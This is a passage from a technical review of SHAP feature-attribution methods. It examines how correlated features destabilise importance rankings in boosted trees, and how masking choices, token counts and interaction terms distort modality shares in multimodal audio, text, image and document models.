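$$\mathrm{Cov}(r, A) = \tfrac{1+\rho}{2}(1-\eta), \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(r, B) = \tfrac{1+\rho}{2}(1-\eta\rho).$$

The second covariance is larger, so the next step uses $B$. Caraker and colleagues concede in an appendix that linear boosting alternates between the features in this case. They attribute the bias to three properties of trees: splits at thresholds, deeper splits that depend on the first split, and random limits on which columns each tree may use. Thresholds could plausibly cause this bias. A split at 20 degrees on the first thermometer leaves a jump in the residuals at exactly that reading, and a split on the second thermometer can match that jump only approximately.

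The overall effect does appear in simulations. In a group of five equally important features with correlation 0.9, the researchers measured how much of the group's importance fell on its top feature. This share rose steadily as they added trees to a single model, but stayed flat when they divided the same number of trees among independently trained models and averaged the scores.

### Stability across repeated runs

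The main simulation has 5,000 rows and 50 features in ten groups of five. The outcome is a weighted sum of the group averages plus noise, with weights from 2 down to 0. The researchers drew new data 50 times, retrained every method each time, and ranked the features by average absolute SHAP value, using the marginal version. They define stability as the average agreement between all pairs of runs:

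$$\text{Stability} = \frac{2}{R(R-1)} \sum_{r < r'} \rho_S\big(I^{(r)}, I^{(r')}\big),$$

where $R = 50$ and $I^{(r)}$ is the list of scores from run $r$. Spearman's coefficient $\rho_S$ is the ordinary correlation applied to ranks. It is 1 if two runs order the features identically and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

The "single best" method trains 30 models with different settings, such as tree depth, and keeps the most accurate one. The large model is one sequence of about 15,000 trees. Seed averaging trains 30 models that differ only in their random seed and averages their SHAP values. DASH, the researchers' own method, trains 200 models with varied settings, discards the inaccurate ones, and averages up to 30 of the rest that use the features differently.

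| Data | Single best | One large model | Seed averaging | DASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, $\rho = 0$ | 0.972 | 0.955 | 0.975 | 0.973 |
| Simulated, $\rho = 0.9$ | 0.958 | 0.938 | 0.978 | 0.977 |
| Simulated, nonlinear, $\rho = 0.9$ | 0.811 | 0.778 | 0.857 | 0.887 |
| Breast Cancer | 0.376 | – | 0.862 | 0.925 |
| Superconductor | 0.840 | 0.721 | 0.924 | 0.964 |
| California Housing | 0.969 | – | 0.977 | 0.978 |

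In the linear simulations, seed averaging does as well as DASH, which suggests that independent training matters more than how DASH selects its models.

The differences at $\rho = 0.9$ look small partly because reordering features within a group barely changes the stability measure. A method that always ranked the ten groups correctly but shuffled the five features in each group at random would have a stability of 0.99. All four methods score below that, so features from different groups must also be swapping ranks. This can happen when a model gives one feature much of its group's credit. Agreement on the top five features shows the instability more clearly. It was about 0.55 for the single best model and 0.43 for the large one, against 0.86 for DASH and 0.92 for seed averaging.

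The Breast Cancer data contain 30 measurements of cell nuclei, and 21 pairs of them correlate above 0.9. Here the researchers kept the data fixed and varied only the training, yet the single best model's stability was 0.376. Part of this instability comes from selecting the best of 30 sets of hyperparameters again in every run. Selecting from 200 candidates lowered stability further, to 0.339. On California Housing, where correlations are milder, DASH's advantage was not statistically significant.

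The simulations also yield an "accuracy" score, the rank correlation between the estimated and true importances. At $\rho = 0.9$ it was 0.988 for DASH and 0.978 for the single best model. But the researchers define the true importances by dividing each group's weight equally among its five features. They acknowledge that a model that relied on one of five near-copies would score lower even if its SHAP values described it perfectly.

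Averaging can do slightly worse than the single best model when the features should not get equal credit. In a separate test, only one of two features affected the outcome. At a correlation of 0.9, DASH gave the other feature 8.9% of the credit, compared with 6.8% for the single best model. At 0.95, DASH gave it 17.3%.

### Why the large model did worst

Caraker and colleagues blame the length of the sequence of trees. The large model had about as many trees as all the DASH models combined and similar limits on columns, but each of its trees depended on all the earlier ones, so a feature's small early lead could grow over 15,000 trees.

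Overfitting could also explain the large model's instability. At $\rho = 0.9$, its root-mean-square prediction error was 0.733, compared with 0.591 for DASH and 0.5 for the noise alone. A model that fits noise will have scores that vary from sample to sample even without correlated features. The large model was also the least stable at $\rho = 0$, where its stability was 0.018 below that of DASH. The gap was 0.039 at $\rho = 0.9$, so nearly half of it doesn't require correlation. A model with 2,000 trees had a stability of 0.956, almost the same as the single best model, so the number of trees alone is a poor predictor of stability.

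Averaging also reduces random variation from any source, but a further experiment compared its effect on variation due to training seeds and variation due to datasets. The researchers combined seven simulated datasets with seven training seeds. For the single best model, the seeds accounted for 41% of the variation in scores and the datasets for 38%. DASH cut the variation due to seeds by 86% and the variation due to datasets by 31%.

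### Differences between boosting, Lasso and random forests

In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker and colleagues predict how unequally different methods treat equally useful features. For Lasso they predict an infinite ratio, which depends on their mistaken claim about how many features it keeps. For boosting they adjust the formula $1/(1-\rho^2)$, which overestimates the ratio, to suit trees with a single split. Such a split captures only $2/\pi$ of the variance of a normally distributed feature, and the corrected formula is

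$$\frac{1}{1 - \tfrac{2}{\pi}\rho^2}.$$

At $\rho = 0.9$ this gives 2.07, close to the measured ratio of 1.99 between the features' split counts.

The correction doesn't carry over to deeper trees. With three levels of splits, the ratio stayed between 1.2 and 1.3 at every correlation tested. With ten levels, it was already 2.2 at $\rho = 0.3$ and rose only to 2.5 at $\rho = 0.9$. Correlation therefore explains little of the inequality in those models.

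Random forests train their trees independently, so the preprint predicts a ratio that approaches 1 as the number of trees $T$ grows, with deviations of order $1/\sqrt{T}$. The stability results fit this, at 0.978 in the simulation and 0.922 on Breast Cancer. However, the argument does not account for the trees sharing one training sample. If one thermometer happens to track growth better in that sample, adding trees will not remove its advantage.

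### Other models and other scores

Further experiments on the Breast Cancer dataset measured the flip rate, which is how often two features swap places in the importance ranking between training runs. Worst perimeter and worst area, which have a correlation of 0.98, had a flip rate of 48% over 50 XGBoost models, close to the 50% expected if their order were random. Of the 435 feature pairs, 162 had a flip rate above 10%. Two other boosting programs, LightGBM and CatBoost, produced 183 and 160 pairs above 10%.

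Each of these runs also used a different test set. When Caraker and colleagues fixed the test set, the number of unstable XGBoost pairs fell from 162 to 102. When they also let every tree use all rows and columns, the seed had no effect and all 50 models were identical. The preprint gives 0.8 as XGBoost's default fraction of rows per tree, but the default is 1. At that setting, the preprint's sample code for checking stability would train 25 identical models and find no instability.

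Neural networks were less stable than boosted trees, with 380 of 435 pairs unstable. Because their scores came from Kernel SHAP, which adds sampling error, the researchers also computed scores for one fixed network 20 times. Sampling error alone made 47 pairs unstable with 50 background rows and 18 with 200 rows, so most of the instability came from retraining.

Permutation importance, the main check on a method other than SHAP, produced 396 unstable pairs, compared with 180 for SHAP in the same experiment. Correlation cannot fully explain this result or the one for neural networks, because the preprint places only 301 of the 435 pairs in the same correlated group.

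Correlated features can also have stable rankings. In data on 32,581 loans from Lending Club, none of the three correlated pairs was unstable, because one feature in each pair was clearly more important. Across 1,325 correlated pairs from six datasets, rankings almost never flipped once the average gap in importance between two features reached about twice its standard deviation across models.

Explanations of single predictions can change too. In a simulation of 10,000 loan applications with five correlated kinds of income, the researchers trained 25 models. For 43% of the 6,602 denied applicants, the top reason for denial depended on which model was used.

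### A survey of 77 datasets

To estimate how common unstable rankings are, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models on each of 77 public datasets, mostly from the OpenML CC-18 benchmark collection. They checked every pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 in absolute value. A pair's flip rate was the share of the 20 models that ranked the two features in the less common order. They called a dataset unstable if any pair had a flip rate above 10%, meaning that at least three of the 20 models disagreed with the majority.

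By this definition 52 datasets, or 68%, were unstable, with a 95% confidence interval of 56% to 77%. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest.

The preprint gives the survey's statistical power, its chance of detecting an unstable pair, as 60% in one place and 32% in another. Both figures follow from the three-model rule, but they apply to different pairs. The probability that at least three of 20 retrained models rank a pair in the less common order is 32% if each model has a 10% chance of doing so, and 60% if each has a 15% chance.

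The researchers conclude that 68% is a conservative lower bound and that the true figure is probably 75% to 85%, but this ignores false alarms. A pair of features with a true flip rate of 5% still exceeds the threshold 8% of the time. A dataset with ten such pairs that varied independently would count as unstable more than half the time. Datasets with more features have more pairs, which may explain part of the jump from 35% to 93%. The definition of instability also gives a flip between two unimportant features the same weight as a flip at the top of the ranking.

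The result depends somewhat on the training settings. When eight of the datasets were tested under three different configurations, between four and six were unstable under each, and four were unstable under all three. The researchers caution that benchmark collections may not represent the data companies use, because analysts may already have removed redundant columns from that data. The survey supports the claim that unstable pairs are common in benchmark tables, but it does not establish a precise rate for models in use.

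### Variation from the explainer

The software that computes SHAP values can also change a ranking when the model stays the same. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared this variation with the effect of retraining, using five kinds of model and four datasets that ranged from 392 medical records to about 46,000 census records. In one set of runs, they changed the training seed and kept the explainer's settings fixed. In the other, they kept the trained model and changed the seed that selects 100 background rows, which supply values for absent features.

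Retraining generally caused more disagreement than the explainer on the two small datasets, but the explainer caused more on the two large ones. These two sources were not fully separated, because Kernel SHAP can also sample which sets of features to evaluate, and the seeds did not fully control that sampling. This work comes from a separate group, but it did not single out correlated features or vary the number of trees, so it is not a replication of first-mover bias.

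Two retrained models can have different scores that are both correct, but if two runs on the same model give different scores, at least one differs from the score obtained with the full training data as background. Using more background rows reduces this error. On a dataset of 45,000 borrowers, the three highest-ranked features of a neural network changed in 49% of comparisons with 100 background rows and in 19% with 1,600.

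Hwang and colleagues also found that conclusions about stability depend on the measure. They set thresholds using randomly generated scores and rankings, then checked how often the variation between runs exceeded them. The Euclidean distance between two lists of scores almost never exceeded its threshold, but for the same neural network, the top three features differed by more than their threshold in 24% to 49% of comparisons, depending on the dataset.

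This contrast is partly due to the thresholds. For the borrower data, the researchers' formula gives a distance threshold of about 0.125, while the distance from a run to the full-background explanation averaged 0.01 or less. The threshold for the top three is so low that any change in which features make the top three exceeds it. Still, the rank changes are real. The highest-ranked feature differed in 43% of comparisons on the borrower data, though only in 4% to 6% on the two small datasets. When several features have nearly equal scores, small changes in the scores can reorder them.

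Scores that are stable across runs can also differ from the scores computed with all the training data as background. Replacing the random background rows with 100 cluster centres made repeated runs agree much more closely with each other. But on the borrower data, 78% to 90% of those runs had a different top three from the full-background explanation. The cluster centres define a different background distribution, and so a different value function.

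In a small test on 79 diabetes cases, conditional scores varied somewhat less between runs than marginal scores. Two runs chose the same top three features in 84% of comparisons with conditional scores and 77% with marginal scores, although the two estimators also used different amounts of sampling. The models stayed fixed in this test, so it doesn't check the prediction of Miroshnikov and colleagues that conditional scores change little between models with similar predictions. Caraker and colleagues leave retraining experiments with conditional SHAP to future work.

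## Masking studies of multimodal models

Suppose a call centre's emotion classifier receives a recording and its transcript, and outputs 1 for an angry caller and −1 for a calm one. Half of all callers are angry, and tone and words always agree. Let $a$ be the emotion in the audio and $t$ the emotion in the transcript, with 1 for anger, −1 for calm and 0 for a blank input. The five models in the table below compute different functions of $a$ and $t$ but give the same output on every real call.

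Most attribution studies of multimodal models use masking, in which they replace parts of the input with a blank and record how the output changes. This uses the baseline value function, with silence or an empty transcript as the reference input $x'$. For an angry call, all five models output 1 on the full input and 0 when both the audio and the transcript are blank.

| Model | Audio alone | Transcript alone | Shapley value (audio, text) | Interaction |
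|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only: $t$ | 0 | 1 | (0, 1) | 0 |
| Audio only: $a$ | 1 | 0 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Average: $(a+t)/2$ | ½ | ½ | (½, ½) | 0 |
| Either suffices: $\max(a,t)$ | 1 | 1 | (½, ½) | −1 |
| Both needed: $\min(a,t)$ | 0 | 0 | (½, ½) | +1 |

The last three models get the same Shapley values, although they would react differently if the transcription software failed. Their outputs for an angry caller would then be ½, 1 and 0. The interaction term in the last column separates them:

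$$\Phi_{AT} = v(\{A,T\}) - v(\{A\}) - v(\{T\}) + v(\varnothing).$$

The interaction between two modalities is negative when either input can stand in for the other, and positive when the model needs both. *Which Modality Decides?* (Hasić, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Shapley value hides this difference because it splits the interaction equally between the modalities. Suppose the model's output is 1 with both inputs and 0 with neither. Audio's Shapley value is then the output with audio alone plus half the interaction, so it is ½ whether either input suffices (1 − ½) or the model needs both (0 + ½).

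The five models agree on every real call, so conditional attribution gives them all the same result. An angry recording always comes with an angry transcript, so the expected output given either modality alone is 1, while the average over all calls is 0. Each modality therefore scores ½, and their interaction is −1.

*Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* (Agarwal, 2025) describes a similar ambiguity in a model that diagnoses pneumonia from a chest X-ray and a doctor's notes. One attribution map highlights hazy regions of the lung, and another highlights the word "cough". Both maps look plausible whether the model combined the two findings or relied on the word alone.

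### Filling in for missing words, sounds and images

In the toy classifier, 0 is a perfect blank because it lies exactly between anger and calm. Real models have no such input, so researchers have tried several substitutes.

The simplest way to mask text is to delete words. *mllm-shap* (Muszyński, Pozorski and Ganzha, 2026), a software package for language models that accept both speech and text, does this but keeps the markers that show whose turn it is to speak. The remaining words move closer together and often no longer form a sentence. *MM-SHAP* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2022), whose modality score several later studies adapt, replaces each absent word with a mask token, which preserves the length of the text. Some of the models it tested were trained to predict masked words, so their training inputs contained such gaps. But a Shapley calculation adds tokens in random order, so about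 half of the inputs it evaluates lack more than half of their tokens. *Investigating Modality Contribution in Audio LLMs for Music* (Morais and Fuentes, 2025) also uses mask tokens, although language models of the kind it studies are trained to predict the next word, not to fill gaps.

Masking studies of audio usually replace the masked segment with silence. Setting part of the waveform to zero preserves the timing of the rest, but it can cut a sound in half and leave a click at the edge. To reduce this, Muszyński and colleagues place the edges at quiet points between words. In 593 analyses of one speech model, they saw no empty or endlessly repeating outputs. This rules out the most obvious failures, but the masked audio could still be unlike anything in the model's training data, since a model can produce fluent output from such inputs.

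*Dr. SHAP-AV* (Cappellazzo, Petridis and Pantic, 2026), a study of speech recognisers that also read lips, sets encoded features to zero instead of the waveform. The encoder has already processed the recording by then, so the features on either side of a gap can contain traces of the missing sound. Morais and Fuentes masked the raw waveform to prevent this leakage. A second problem is that an encoder does not output a zero vector for silence. *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by running a silent recording through the encoder and using the result as the reference.

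For images, Parcalabescu and Frank turned patches black. A black square can look like an object, and a photograph full of them resembles few training images. Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) chose their substitutes by experiment in *DocXEval*, a comparison of attribution methods for models that read scanned documents. They replaced between 10% and 80% of the features with each candidate and kept the one that reduced the model's accuracy least. This was a mask token for text, an average image for the image, and a zero vector for word positions. They reason that every candidate removes information, so any extra loss of accuracy probably comes from off-distribution inputs. However, a substitute that leaves some information in place would also reduce accuracy only slightly, and this test would favour it.

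The choice of blank can change which modality appears to matter more. Suppose the call centre's model treats a silent recording as calm, with $a = -1$, while an empty transcript still counts as 0. For the model that averages its inputs, the four values of $v$ are −½ with nothing present, ½ with audio alone, 0 with the transcript alone and 1 with both. The Shapley values become 1 for audio and ½ for text, so audio gets two thirds of the credit even though the model weights the modalities equally.

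The next table lists the value functions of the multimodal studies. None of them measured how strongly the modalities depend on each other.

| Study | Output explained | Filling for absent features | Relation between modalities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcalabescu and Frank | model's prediction, such as whether image and caption match | mask tokens, black patches | varied by using wrong captions |
| Morais and Fuentes | scores of the words in the original answer | mask tokens, silence | as found in the benchmark |
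| Cappellazzo and colleagues | log-probability of each transcribed token | zeroed encoder features | altered by adding noise to the audio |
| Muszyński and colleagues | similarity to the original output | deleted words, silence | as found in the prompts |
| Saifullah and colleagues | probability of the predicted class | mask tokens, average image, zeroed positions | as found in the documents |
| Hasić and colleagues | log-odds of the predicted class | generated text and images | independent by design in one test |

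Cappellazzo and colleagues define their value function as a conditional expectation but compute it by running the model once with the masked features set to zero. As with Kernel SHAP, the result can differ from the stated definition. For the call centre's text-only model, this computation would give (0, 1) instead of (½, ½).

### From token scores to modality shares

Most of these studies give a score to every word, sound segment or image patch and then add up the scores within each modality. Parcalabescu and Frank define the share of the text as

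$$\text{T-SHAP} = \frac{\sum_{j \in T} |\phi_j|}{\sum_{j \in T} |\phi_j| + \sum_{j \in I} |\phi_j|},$$

where $T$ contains the text tokens and $I$ the image patches. The share of the image is the remainder.

The purpose of the absolute values is to measure whether a token affects the output at all, in either direction, but their sums lose the efficiency property. Suppose two sound segments score 0.6 and −0.5, and the single word of a transcript scores 0.9. The audio contributes 0.1 to an output of 1, but its share of the summed absolute values is 55%. Estimation errors also add to the total, because an error in either direction turns a true score of zero into a positive absolute value. A modality with many irrelevant tokens can therefore get a substantial share.

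The number of tokens affects each modality's share even if every score is exact. Suppose the call centre's model can detect anger from any single word or sound segment. If the call has 50 sound segments and 7 words, all 57 pieces are interchangeable and each scores 1/57, so audio's share is 88%. Regrouping the sound into 7 segments, one per word, reduces that share to 50%, although the model and the call are the same. If the model instead averages the two modalities and adds up evidence within each, audio's share is 50% under both groupings. Grouping thus affects the shares when a model's inputs interact or substitute for one another, as one would expect of a model trained on redundant inputs.

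These token counts come from *SGPA* (Pozorski, Muszyński and Ganzha, 2026), a method that divides a recording into words. It uses a speech recogniser to locate each character of the transcript in the audio, moves the boundaries to nearby points where the sound is quiet and stable, and then merges the characters into words. On 100 short spoken prompts, this reduced about 50 audio tokens to about 7 segments. With a synthetic female voice, the average number of model runs per prompt fell from 2,552 to 59, and the computing time from half an hour to about a minute.

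Pozorski and colleagues also report that the regrouping changed how evenly the scores were spread, with large effects of up to 1.37 standard deviations on an entropy measure. They divide the entropy by $\sqrt n$ to correct for the number of segments $n$, but the result still depends on $n$. If all scores were equal, the measure would be $\ln 7/\sqrt7 = 0.74$ for 7 segments and $\ln 50/\sqrt{50} = 0.55$ for 50. Some of the reported change therefore comes from the number of segments alone and would appear whatever the model did. The researchers also caution that scores under the two groupings are not directly comparable, because a Shapley value depends on the set of players.

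The *mllm-shap* package uses the same grouping. In one example, a model received a three-second recording and an instruction to transcribe it. The audio scored 0.81 and the word "transcribe" scored 0.10. The model may still need the instruction despite this low score. If it failed whenever the instruction or any one of seven spoken words was missing, each of the eight would score ⅛, and the audio would have 88% of the credit.

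Parcalabescu and Frank try to keep token counts from determining the result by cutting the image into about as many patches as the text has tokens, usually 16. Morais and Fuentes do the same with sound, so a 10-second clip with a 100-token question is cut into 100-millisecond windows. But this makes the way an image or clip is divided depend on the length of the text. Morais and Fuentes acknowledge that their windows may be too short to contain anything a listener would recognise.

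*A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (Pollard and Wray, 2025) instead reports two shares for each modality in models that answer multiple-choice questions about videos. One share is based on the sum of the absolute scores in the modality, and the other on their average. The results on one dataset for FrozenBiLM, an early model tested on 10 frames per video, were as follows.

| Share | Video | Question | Answer options |
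|---|---|---|---|
| Summed scores | 9% | 33% | 58% |
| Average score per feature | 31% | 46% | 23% |

The answer options rank first by one measure and last by the other. Averaging the scores per feature is not a neutral correction either. For the call centre's averaging model with 50 sound segments and 7 words, each segment would score 0.01 and each word 0.07, so audio's per-feature share would be 12% even though the model gives audio and words equal weight. Pollard and Wray also found that adding answer options alone raised the video's contribution, so the share depends on the test format as well as the model.

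### Balance and accuracy

These shares were originally meant to show whether a multimodal model had come to use only one modality. Earlier researchers had tested this by removing or swapping one modality and measuring the loss of accuracy, and had reached opposite conclusions about whether vision-and-language models relied more on text or on images. Parcalabescu and Frank object that accuracy may not reflect a modality's influence. A model might use the image and still answer wrongly, in which case removing the image does not lower accuracy. The test also fails when the task is to say whether a caption fits an image. If the caption and image do not match, "no match" is still the correct answer after another random image is swapped in, so accuracy may not fall even for a model that compared the two carefully.

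They used their own score to examine six models on four kinds of task. CLIP used the two modalities about equally, LXMERT leaned towards the image and four versions of ALBEF leaned towards the text. They conclude that models that rely mainly on one modality do not all favour the same one. Their tests usefully included random captions and captions with one altered phrase as well as matching captions, so the text did not always repeat what the image showed. The share does not show whether a balanced model combined the two modalities or could have managed with either, because the models that average the inputs, accept either one or require both would all appear perfectly balanced.

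Morais and Fuentes applied the score to two language models that answer questions about music. They used the MuChoMusic benchmark, where each question comes with a clip and several possible answers, and ran it with and without a worked example in the prompt.

| Model | Accuracy with example | Audio share with example | Accuracy without example | Audio share without example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
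| MU-LLaMA | 30% | 50% | 32% | 47% |
| Qwen-Audio | 44% | 23% | 47% | 21% |

The more accurate model had the lower audio share, and the share did not differ noticeably between correct and incorrect answers. The researchers conclude that accuracy and modality use are unrelated, but two models are weak evidence for that. Their narrower conclusion, that balanced use does not guarantee good performance, is better supported.

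MU-LLaMA's balance may not mean much. Its accuracy is only slightly above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. If its scores were mostly random variation of similar size in both modalities, the matched token counts would still produce a share close to 50%. This would fit its negative audio scores, which were as large as its positive ones and spread throughout the clips. Estimation error could contribute to such variation, since the researchers used the software's default of ten random samples.

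Qwen-Audio's audio share was low, but for questions about a single event, such as a bell, the positive audio scores often fell on the moment when the event occurred. The researchers found this in 13 question-and-answer pairs for which they had marked the relevant moments by hand. The model evidently used the sound at least sometimes, even though its text scores were much larger.

Morais and Fuentes cite work in which language models without audio did as well on the benchmark as audio models. Two of the options are often easy to eliminate from the wording alone, and guessing between the other two gives 50% accuracy. The text therefore contains part of the information that the clip was supposed to provide. A low audio share could mean that the model makes little use of sound, or that the questions rarely require it.

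### Speech recognition with lip-reading

Speech sounds and lip movements are dependent modalities because the same articulation produces both. Lip movements are less informative, since many speech sounds look alike. Cappellazzo and colleagues examined six speech recognisers that use both, in conditions ranging from clean speech to a signal-to-noise ratio of −10 decibels, where the noise is ten times as powerful as the speech.

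They first removed each modality completely. In clean conditions, the recognisers made about as many errors without video as with it. Without audio, the error rate of most of them rose by a factor of between 10 and 100. Yet for most models, the audio share in clean conditions was only between 63% and 73% on LRS3, a collection of TED talks. That leaves roughly a third for video, not the near-zero share that the removal results might suggest.

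These results are compatible because removing a whole modality and computing token-level Shapley values test the recogniser on different inputs. Suppose a word has two audio tokens and one video token, and the recogniser needs any two of the three. It still works without video but fails with video alone, so treating each modality as one player gives audio a score of 1 and video a score of 0. Treating each token as a player gives every token ⅓, because the second token added completes the word and each token is equally likely to be second. Video gets a third of the credit because it helps when part of the audio is missing. The recognisers in these studies may work somewhat like this, although taking absolute values and switching from error rates to log-probabilities could also contribute to the difference.

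As noise increased, most models shifted towards video. At −10 decibels the audio share on LRS3 was between 39% and 46% for most of them. Results on LRS2, a collection of BBC programmes, cover four models:

| Model | Clean speech | 0 decibels | −10 decibels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-AVSR | 65.4% | 62.2% | 46.0% |
| Omni-AVSR | 59.9% | 57.3% | 42.7% |
| Auto-AVSR | 56.5% | 56.3% | 55.3% |
| Whisper-Flamingo | 94.7% | 93.1% | 88.3% |

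Auto-AVSR hardly adapts. The researchers attribute this to its use of fixed weights to merge the two streams, regardless of input quality.

The trend within each model is fairly convincing, because only the noise changes while the masking procedure stays the same, and two ways of estimating the Shapley values gave similar results. The absolute level is harder to interpret. Cappellazzo and colleagues call an audio share of about 40% in heavy noise a persistent bias, because they would expect the models to depend almost entirely on video. But they have no independent measure of how much usable speech remains in the recording, so they have no correct share to compare it with. The score also uses absolute values, so a noisy sound segment that pushes the model towards the wrong word counts as an audio contribution. Part of the 40% could therefore be harm from the noise rather than reliance on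 the speech.

Whisper-Flamingo's results also weaken the claim that these patterns are intrinsic to each model's architecture. At −10 decibels, its audio share was 40% on LRS3 and 88% on LRS2. The researchers suspect that its video encoder, which they say was tuned only on LRS3, works poorly on LRS2. This is plausible, but it would mean that training data changed the share far more than most differences between architectures did.

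Recognition difficulty had little effect on the audio share. At a given noise level, the average share typically differed by only 3 to 7 percentage points between recordings that a model transcribed well and those it transcribed badly, whereas noise changed it by up to 27 points in the same comparison. The share is therefore of little use to a developer deciding which transcripts to distrust.

The calculation also leaves out a third source of information, the tokens the model has already produced. Each score concerns the next token given those earlier ones, which remain in place in every masked input. If "thank" makes "you" nearly certain, neither sound nor lip movements can add much to the prediction of "you". The scores therefore measure only what each modality adds to the transcript so far.

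### Redundancy within the audio

Dependence can make scores unstable even in a model with a single modality. In a speech recording, neighbouring moments are similar, and the speaker's voice is recognisable from almost any part. Shen and colleagues tested how this affects retrained models by fine-tuning wav2vec2, a pretrained speech model, with nine random seeds on each of three tasks: identifying a speaker's gender, identifying the speaker, and understanding a spoken command. Accuracy was at least 99% on every task, and the nine versions agreed on nearly all predictions.

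For each pair of models, the researchers then compared the 20% of the input with the highest importance scores. Two random selections would overlap by about 20%. The overlap was below 60% for most combinations of task and method. Integrated Gradients was generally the most consistent method, but its overlap did not exceed 50% on most tasks with the finest divisions of the input. LIME, which fits a simple model to randomly masked copies of the input, barely exceeded the random level. LIME's own sampling may explain part of this low overlap, so the result does not isolate the effect of retraining.

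Summing the fine-grained scores over whole words did not help. Agreement rose much higher only when the researchers silenced whole words from the start, and only for spoken commands. The order matters because the information in a word is redundant. Suppose a word lasts 400 milliseconds and any 10 milliseconds of it are enough to recognise it. Silencing one 10-millisecond piece at a time changes nothing, so all 40 pieces score zero and so does their sum. Silencing the whole word removes every copy of the information and shows the word's full effect.

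This solution works only when the important information is in identifiable words. The cues for gender and speaker identity run through the entire recording, and the researchers found no consistently reliable method for them. They suspect that highly correlated features are the cause, but they did not measure or vary the correlation.

### One document model, two dominant modalities

Which modality appears dominant in a trained model can also depend on the attribution method. Saifullah and colleagues show this with LayoutLMv3, which classifies scanned documents from four inputs: the words, their order, their location on the page and an image of the page. They applied three methods to a sample from RVL-CDIP, a collection of 16 document types such as letters and budgets. For each document, they selected the top 10% of features and counted how many belonged to each modality.

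When features are ranked by the model's attention weights, the image accounts for up to 80% of the important ones. Occlusion also ranks the image first, with moderate shares for the text and its location. Integrated Gradients ranks the text first and its location second.

Some of this disagreement comes from how the shares are calculated. The attention weights cover only text and image tokens, while the other two methods also score order and location. On a page with 300 words and 196 image patches, ranking the features at random would give the image a 40% share under attention, which has one feature per word, but 18% under the other two methods, which have three. Integrated Gradients also tended to give a word's content a positive score and its location a negative one, or the reverse. Adding these scores before selecting the top features could have changed its result.

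The methods also measure different things. Attention weights show how much one token draws on another inside the model, and they have no value function. Occlusion gives low scores to redundant features, as in the tumour example. Document images are particularly prone to redundancy because software extracts the text from the same scan. At the 224 by 224 pixel resolution the researchers mention, the image doesn't fully duplicate the text, because a page with 50 lines has fewer than five pixels per line. But headings, tables and paragraphs remain visible, and they often reveal the document type as well as the words do.

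Model accuracy also does not show whether a model uses the image. BERT, which takes only text as input, classified 89.7% of RVL-CDIP documents correctly, compared with 94.1% for LayoutLMv3. The text is therefore sufficient for most documents, but LayoutLMv3 could still be using the image for them.

Saifullah and colleagues favour occlusion because it performed best overall in their tests of faithfulness. Many of those tests replace features with the same substitutes that occlusion uses and check whether the output changes in line with the scores. This gives occlusion an advantage, because it already measures such changes. Occlusion and Integrated Gradients also gave similar results in some cases. On receipts and forms, where the model labels individual words, both gave the image almost no importance.

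### Generated references and a separate interaction share

Hasić and colleagues use realistic alternatives instead of blank inputs. Their method, Counterfactual Modality Attribution, uses generative models to edit an image and its text until a classifier changes its prediction. It then runs the classifier on four inputs: the original pair, the edited pair, and the two mixed pairs that combine one original with one edit. It uses the four predictions to calculate an effect for each modality and an interaction, then averages the results over several edits. The edited pair is meant to look realistic, but the image and text in a mixed pair may contradict each other, as they may in Hessel and Lee's EMAP method.

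The test used classifiers whose dominant modality was known. Each input combined a picture of a coloured digit with a text record containing another number. One classifier had learned to output the digit in the picture, and another the number in the text. The table shows how often each method identified the dominant modality on 100 inputs per classifier.

| Method | Image classifier | Text classifier |
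|---|---|---|
| Input × Gradient | 94.3% | 12.0% |
| Kernel SHAP | 99.7% | 40.0% |
| MM-SHAP | 28.0% | 97.0% |
| InterSHAP | 100% | 100% |
| Counterfactual Modality Attribution | 100% | 100% |

The first three methods mostly identified the same modality regardless of which one the classifier used. For instance, MM-SHAP gave the text an average share of 55% in the classifier that used the picture. The new method and the earlier InterSHAP both calculate a separate interaction term, and neither made any errors.

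The two numbers in each input were independent, so dependence between modalities cannot explain the failures. Independence also means that the perfect results come from the easy case, in which the number in the text doesn't help a classifier learn to report the digit in the picture. If the two numbers always matched, both classifiers would be correct on every input whichever modality they used, and the researchers could not have inferred from the training task which modality each classifier relied on.

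Counterfactual references can also give non-unique scores when modalities are redundant. The call centre model that needs both inputs to signal anger changes its prediction if the recording is made calm and the transcript is left angry. With that edit as the reference, audio has an effect of 2, while the text effect and the interaction are both 0. An equally small edit to the transcript would attribute the whole effect to text. The method favours edits close to the original and does not require both modalities to change, so the result can depend on which edit the search finds. Hasić and colleagues state that their scores depend on the search and its constraints.

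For their summary tables, the researchers divide the absolute value of each term by the sum of the three absolute values. In the call centre example with neutral blanks, the model that accepts either input would have shares of 33% each for audio, text and interaction, and the model that needs both would have an interaction share of 100%. The shares omit the sign of the interaction, which indicates whether the modalities duplicate or complete each other, although the method keeps the signed values for each case. When the researchers applied the method to a commercial model and 47 dermatology cases, the average interaction share was between 28% and 38%, depending on the length of the written description. This could reflect descriptions that repeat what the photograph shows, or diagnoses that require both the photograph and the description.

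In another experiment, Hasić and colleagues added a hospital marker to some chest X-rays and trained a classifier to treat it as a sign of disease. The accompanying report received 72% of the attribution on ordinary inputs, while the image received 78% on inputs where the classifier followed the marker. The researchers could verify that the classifier followed the marker because they kept only cases where the marker contradicted the other evidence. If the marker and the report had both pointed to disease, the prediction would have been the same whichever one the classifier followed.

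## Tests that separate audio from text

Calls in which tone and words always agree cannot show which of the two an emotion classifier relies on. An experimenter has to create calls that rarely occur, for example by asking an actor to read calm words in an angry voice. On these calls, the five call-centre models give different outputs, where 1 means anger and −1 means calm.

| Model | Angry voice, calm words | Calm voice, angry words |
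|---|---|---|
| Text only | −1 | 1 |
| Audio only | 1 | −1 |
| Average | 0 | 0 |
| Either suffices | 1 | 1 |
| Both needed | −1 | −1 |

Distinguishing a model that uses only audio from one that detects anger in either the voice or the words requires testing both kinds of conflict. Both models label a clip as angry when the voice is angry and the words are calm. When the voice is calm and the words are angry, only the second model does.

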